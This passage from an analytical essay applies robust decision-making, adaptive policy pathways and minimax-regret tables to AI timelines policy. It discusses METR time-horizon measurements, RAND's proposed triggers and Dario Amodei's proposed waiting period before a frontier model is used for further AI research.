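Suppose one wall fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The program finds that 150 of those failures are among the 180 futures in which the sea rises more than 80 centimetres and the land sinks. These two conditions cover 75% of the failures (150/200), and the wall fails in 83% of the futures that meet them (150/180). The council now knows what to guard against, although nobody has estimated how likely such a rise is. In the fifth step, people who disagree about the odds can still reach the same decision if their estimates all fall on the same side of the threshold.

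RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's existing plan did badly mainly when declining rainfall coincided with scarcer imported water and slower groundwater refill. Managers could look for measures against that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

Two publications on advanced AI use parts of this approach. Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that do reasonably well in several futures, but they compare the strategies in words, without simulating them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a simulation built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how long a given policy would delay certain AI milestones. He reports the median of a wide range of results, and that median depends on how likely the modellers consider each set of assumptions. A robust analysis would concentrate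 on the simulated futures in which the policy achieves nothing and identify what they have in common.

A full analysis would be harder for AI than for water. Hydrologists disagree about details, but they have models that reproduce past floods. No model of AI development has a comparable record, so analysts would have to run several rival models and trust only conclusions that held in most of them.

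### Planning in stages

A robust policy can change over time. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which combines earlier ideas about adaptive planning. Planners first list the possible actions and work out when each would stop being good enough. They express this tipping point as a condition rather than a date. The town's present wall might be adequate until the sea has risen 40 centimetres, which could happen in 2060 in one scenario and 2100 in another.

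They then draw a map, like a metro map, of the possible sequences of actions. The map shows dead ends. For example, if the council lets a developer build right behind the wall, it may never be able to widen the base and raise the wall. Finally, the planners choose a first step that keeps good routes open, decide what to monitor, and set triggers for moving to the next step.

A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the next action takes time:

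trigger level = tipping point − (speed of change × time needed to act)

A council might need a new barrier, which takes 15 years to build, by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres. It must start building when the rise reaches 25 centimetres if the sea is rising one centimetre a year, or 10 centimetres if it is rising two. Under London's plan for the Thames estuary, officials similarly monitor sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or delay major decisions, including what should eventually replace the Thames Barrier.

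### An example with invented costs

The figures in this example are invented and combine spending and harm in arbitrary units. A government considers three futures, in which strong AI comes within five years, in about twenty years, or not this century. It can act now by imposing strict rules and building full emergency capacity. It can adapt by preparing its responses and using triggers to decide when to carry them out. Or it can wait.

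The regret of a policy *a* in a future *s* is its cost minus the cost of the policy that would have been best in that future:

regret(*a*, *s*) = cost(*a*, *s*) − lowest cost of any policy in *s*

The table gives each cost, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Within five years | In about twenty years | Not this century | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 (0) | 25 (15) | 30 (30) | 30 |
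| Adapt by triggers | 35 (15) | 10 (0) | 5 (5) | **15** |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 40 (30) | 0 (0) | 80 |

Savage proposed in 1951 that one should choose the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, and by that rule the government should adapt. A government that only wanted to minimise its largest possible cost would act now, since 30 is less than 35. The two rules differ because acting now costs 30 in a century without strong AI, when the government could have avoided the whole cost.

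The result depends on timely warning. If the warning comes so late that adapting costs 80 when strong AI arrives within five years, the greatest regret from adapting is 60 (80 − 20). The greatest regret from acting now is 30, so acting now is the better choice. The two policies tie when adapting costs 50 in that future, because 50 − 20 = 30.

Adding probabilities shows when a disagreement about dates should change the decision. If the warning is timely, adapting has a lower expected cost than acting now for anyone who puts the chance of strong AI within five years below 50%, however they divide the remaining probability. If the warning is late, that threshold falls to 20%. The expert panel gave a 20% chance for 2039, so its chance within five years must be lower, while the Metaculus median implies a little under 50%. The panel should therefore adapt in either case, but the Metaculus users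 should adapt only if the warning will be timely and act now if it will be late. For this government, finding out how much warning it would get may be worth more than a better forecast of the date.

### What RAND advises

Sarma and colleagues want officials to use forecasts of AGI within a few years as military planners use scenarios such as a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war because it is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability.

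Decision-makers weigh the risks of preparing too early against those of preparing too late. If strong AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, and everyone will see who failed. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for experts, tests and monitoring that it could use anyway. But premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easier to overlook, partly because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

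One proposal is to separate measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise within government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements and a wait-and-see approach to jobs. For measures in the second group, officials should state which timeline they are assuming and when they will reconsider.

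Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments, either of which would mean revising the assumptions behind the longer timelines. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

The same study also warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People also disagree about what a milestone means once it is reached. The two passages are compatible if a trigger starts a review and leaves the response open. However, a government that commits only to a review can still decide to do nothing. A sensible middle course would be to set in advance who will conduct the review, how soon it must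 happen, and which measures it must consider.

### Has AI crossed the triggers?

The evidence on several-week projects is borderline, so the answer depends on how one measures. METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. This progress is faster than an informed forecast made in January, when Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted a task length of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

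If a working week is 40 hours, one more doubling would reach two weeks, the shortest length that could count as "multiweek". But these are 50% horizons, and the 80% horizons are much shorter.

The measurements are imprecise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the November results, say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks.

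In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, so AI may already have crossed the two-week threshold or still be well short of it.

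Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI does less well on tests closer to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and fail 75% of its complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. An agent that fails at more than half of the tasks that take a few hours is not ready to work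 alone for several weeks. METR's tasks mostly have clear measures of success, which probably explains much of why AI does better on them. The first trigger has therefore not clearly been met, but AI is close enough to it that a government with any preparations to make should hold the review now.

The second trigger, automating more than half of AI research, has no agreed unit of measurement. Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026, so by that measure Anthropic had already passed the threshold. But *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives a September figure of only 26% for the share of research and development that Claude leads. "Leads" is probably stricter than RAND's "substantially automates", and code is only part of research, so the share that meets RAND's definition could lie anywhere between the two figures. That share also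 depends on whether one counts tasks or hours, since AI might do most of the tasks but leave people the ones that take longest.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a trigger has been met, and a trigger that only the company can observe is of limited use to a government. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it might help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence was redacted. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI companies agree on standard measurements, because no company wants to be the first to publish figures that could attract regulators.

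### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a policy that works in stages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

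The law would also require a company that had built a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He wants to draw a line somewhere between ordinary uses, such as having AI write code that filters data, and AI that builds its own successors without people understanding what it is doing.

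This resembles an adaptive pathway. A new model is the trigger, the wait is the first action, and the agency can then extend the wait. The outline is vaguer about what "significantly greater" means and what evidence would justify an extension. If only large jumps count, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Anthropic has begun with a weaker version. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to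 improve security and alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developers intend).

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement. A 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because other research at the company continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians from one group's model and are very uncertain.

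Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a good measure of what Anthropic gave up, but not of how much time society gained. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost laughable. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow after self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 84 days.

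Lifland supports the longer wait but thinks it is far too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. The dispute is about how hard the safety problem is, so calculating how many weeks a given rule would gain cannot settle it. A wait of two or three months makes sense as a first stage if there are specific tests to run in that time and the agency can extend the wait when a model fails them.

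### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of seeking this with his plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small customised models that businesses use.

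The arithmetic behind the charge is correct. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion a year, but half if it earns $10 million. Sarma and colleagues list the same danger among the drawbacks of premature regulation. People can also worry about capture and still want regulation. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no rules are needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

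The charge fits the audits and evaluators much better than it fits the waiting period. The wait would apply to frontier models far more capable than earlier ones, so a small company adapting an existing model should not face it. It would set the leaders back most, because a competitor could catch up while they waited.

Two other parts of Amodei's plan count against the charge. Companies that seek favourable regulation often want one national law that overrides stricter local ones and protects companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as opposing both. Under his plan, states could go further than federal law in most areas, and complying with the law would not shield a company that had failed to take reasonable care.

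None of this reveals Amodei's motives. Anthropic, which had gone public less than two weeks earlier, would benefit from rules designed around its existing practices. Congress could guard against regulatory capture by exempting models below a certain level of capability, charging the largest developers for the audits, and letting people with no stake in the companies decide what counts as "significantly greater". VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, so the exemption would need limits. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law, though the companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House.

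### What if there is no time to adapt?

Adaptive planning assumes that a government can see a change coming and finish responding before the damage is done. A fast takeoff could make that impossible. The trigger formula for the flood wall needs a different form here, because AI's time horizon grows by doubling:

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(time needed to act / doubling time)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can do software tasks that take a person a month (167 hours), and that a government needs a year to respond. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, the government should start responding when that length reaches about 17 hours. METR's estimates passed 17 hours between February and November 2026. With the older doubling time of seven months, the government should start at about 51 hours, which the latest estimate has not quite reached.

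RAND's trigger of several-week projects looks late by this standard. At the current speed, going from two-week projects to month-long ones would take less than four months, which is enough time only for a government that has already prepared its response. Sarma and colleagues do not say what danger their triggers are meant to precede or how long a response would take, and without knowing both, nobody can tell whether a trigger is early enough.

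Governments could respond faster if legislatures passed emergency powers now, with limits and an expiry date, for use only once a trigger is met. In the illustration, cutting the response time from a year to three months would raise the trigger from 17 hours to about 94. Legislators would be right to hesitate, because officials might misuse such powers. In Predd and colleagues' exercises, some players wanted to bypass normal procedures when they thought time was short.

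This does not help if the takeoff happens abruptly or inside a company that tells nobody. Some measures therefore have to come before any warning, especially those that take years and would be useless if late, such as protecting a company's most powerful models from theft. Sarma and colleagues accept this for security, and advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines there. In the invented example, too, acting now becomes the better policy once late adaptation costs more than 50.

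### Whose futures and whose costs?

The result of a robustness analysis depends on which futures and policies someone chooses to include and how they measure failure. In the invented example, leaving out the future without strong AI makes acting now and adapting tie, each with a greatest regret of 15. An official who leaves out that future because it seems too unlikely therefore removes the reason for preferring to adapt, perhaps without noticing.

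Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change which policy the regret rule favours. Suppose a crash programme would cost nothing if strong AI came within five years, because it would pay for itself, but would cost 90 in either other future. Its greatest regret is 90, so it would be rejected. But it lowers the best cost in the first future from 20 to 0, which raises the greatest regret from adapting to 35, while that from acting now stays at 30, so acting now becomes the preferred policy. This is a serious defect in the regret rule and a good reason to use other rules as well.

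The costs also depend on value judgments. Suppose the 35 for adapting within five years consists of 5 in spending and 30 in harm to people, and all the other costs, both of adapting and of acting now, are spending. Someone who accepts the same facts but counts harm twice as heavily would raise the 35 to 65, which is over the threshold of 50, and would act now.

RAND's advice contains a value of this kind. Sarma and colleagues say that doing well across futures means, for government, maintaining America's competitive advantage. A strategy could pass this test in every future and still fail badly for people elsewhere, or for Americans who consider the race itself the main danger. Sarma and colleagues say they do not prescribe which values to prioritise, but this goal affects which policies appear robust.

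Defenders of robust decision making can reply that expected utility requires the same choices and often makes them harder to see by combining them into a single number. Analysts can publish their lists, let critics add futures, and rerun the comparison with different weights. If adapting performs best under every set of weights the parties propose, they can agree on it without agreeing on values. If the best option changes with the weights, they at least know that their disagreement is political and that another forecast will not resolve it.

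### Can a government afford to prepare for everything?

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Money spent preparing for strong AI also cannot be spent on problems that people have today. A planner who funded a separate programme for each scenario would soon run out of money, so robust planning relies on measures that are useful in several scenarios. For example, a team that can test AI systems independently is useful whether the danger is a cyberattack, a pathogen or a company's false claim to have built AGI.

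A sceptic about strong AI can still ask why anyone should pay even the cost of adapting. In the invented example, adapting costs 5 in a century without strong AI, while waiting costs nothing. Waiting has the lower expected cost only for someone at least 86% sure that strong AI will not arrive this century. The expert panel put the chance that it will not arrive at about 20%, at least for AI that can do desk work. Real costs would change the threshold, but a sceptic would still have to defend a figure of this kind for the whole century, not just show that AGI is unlikely by 2030.

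Acting in stages also costs less, because the most expensive measures can wait until there is evidence that they are needed. Help for displaced workers can depend on observed job losses, although Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work. A government could pass the law and build the payment system now, at modest cost, and pay out most of the money only if unemployment rises.
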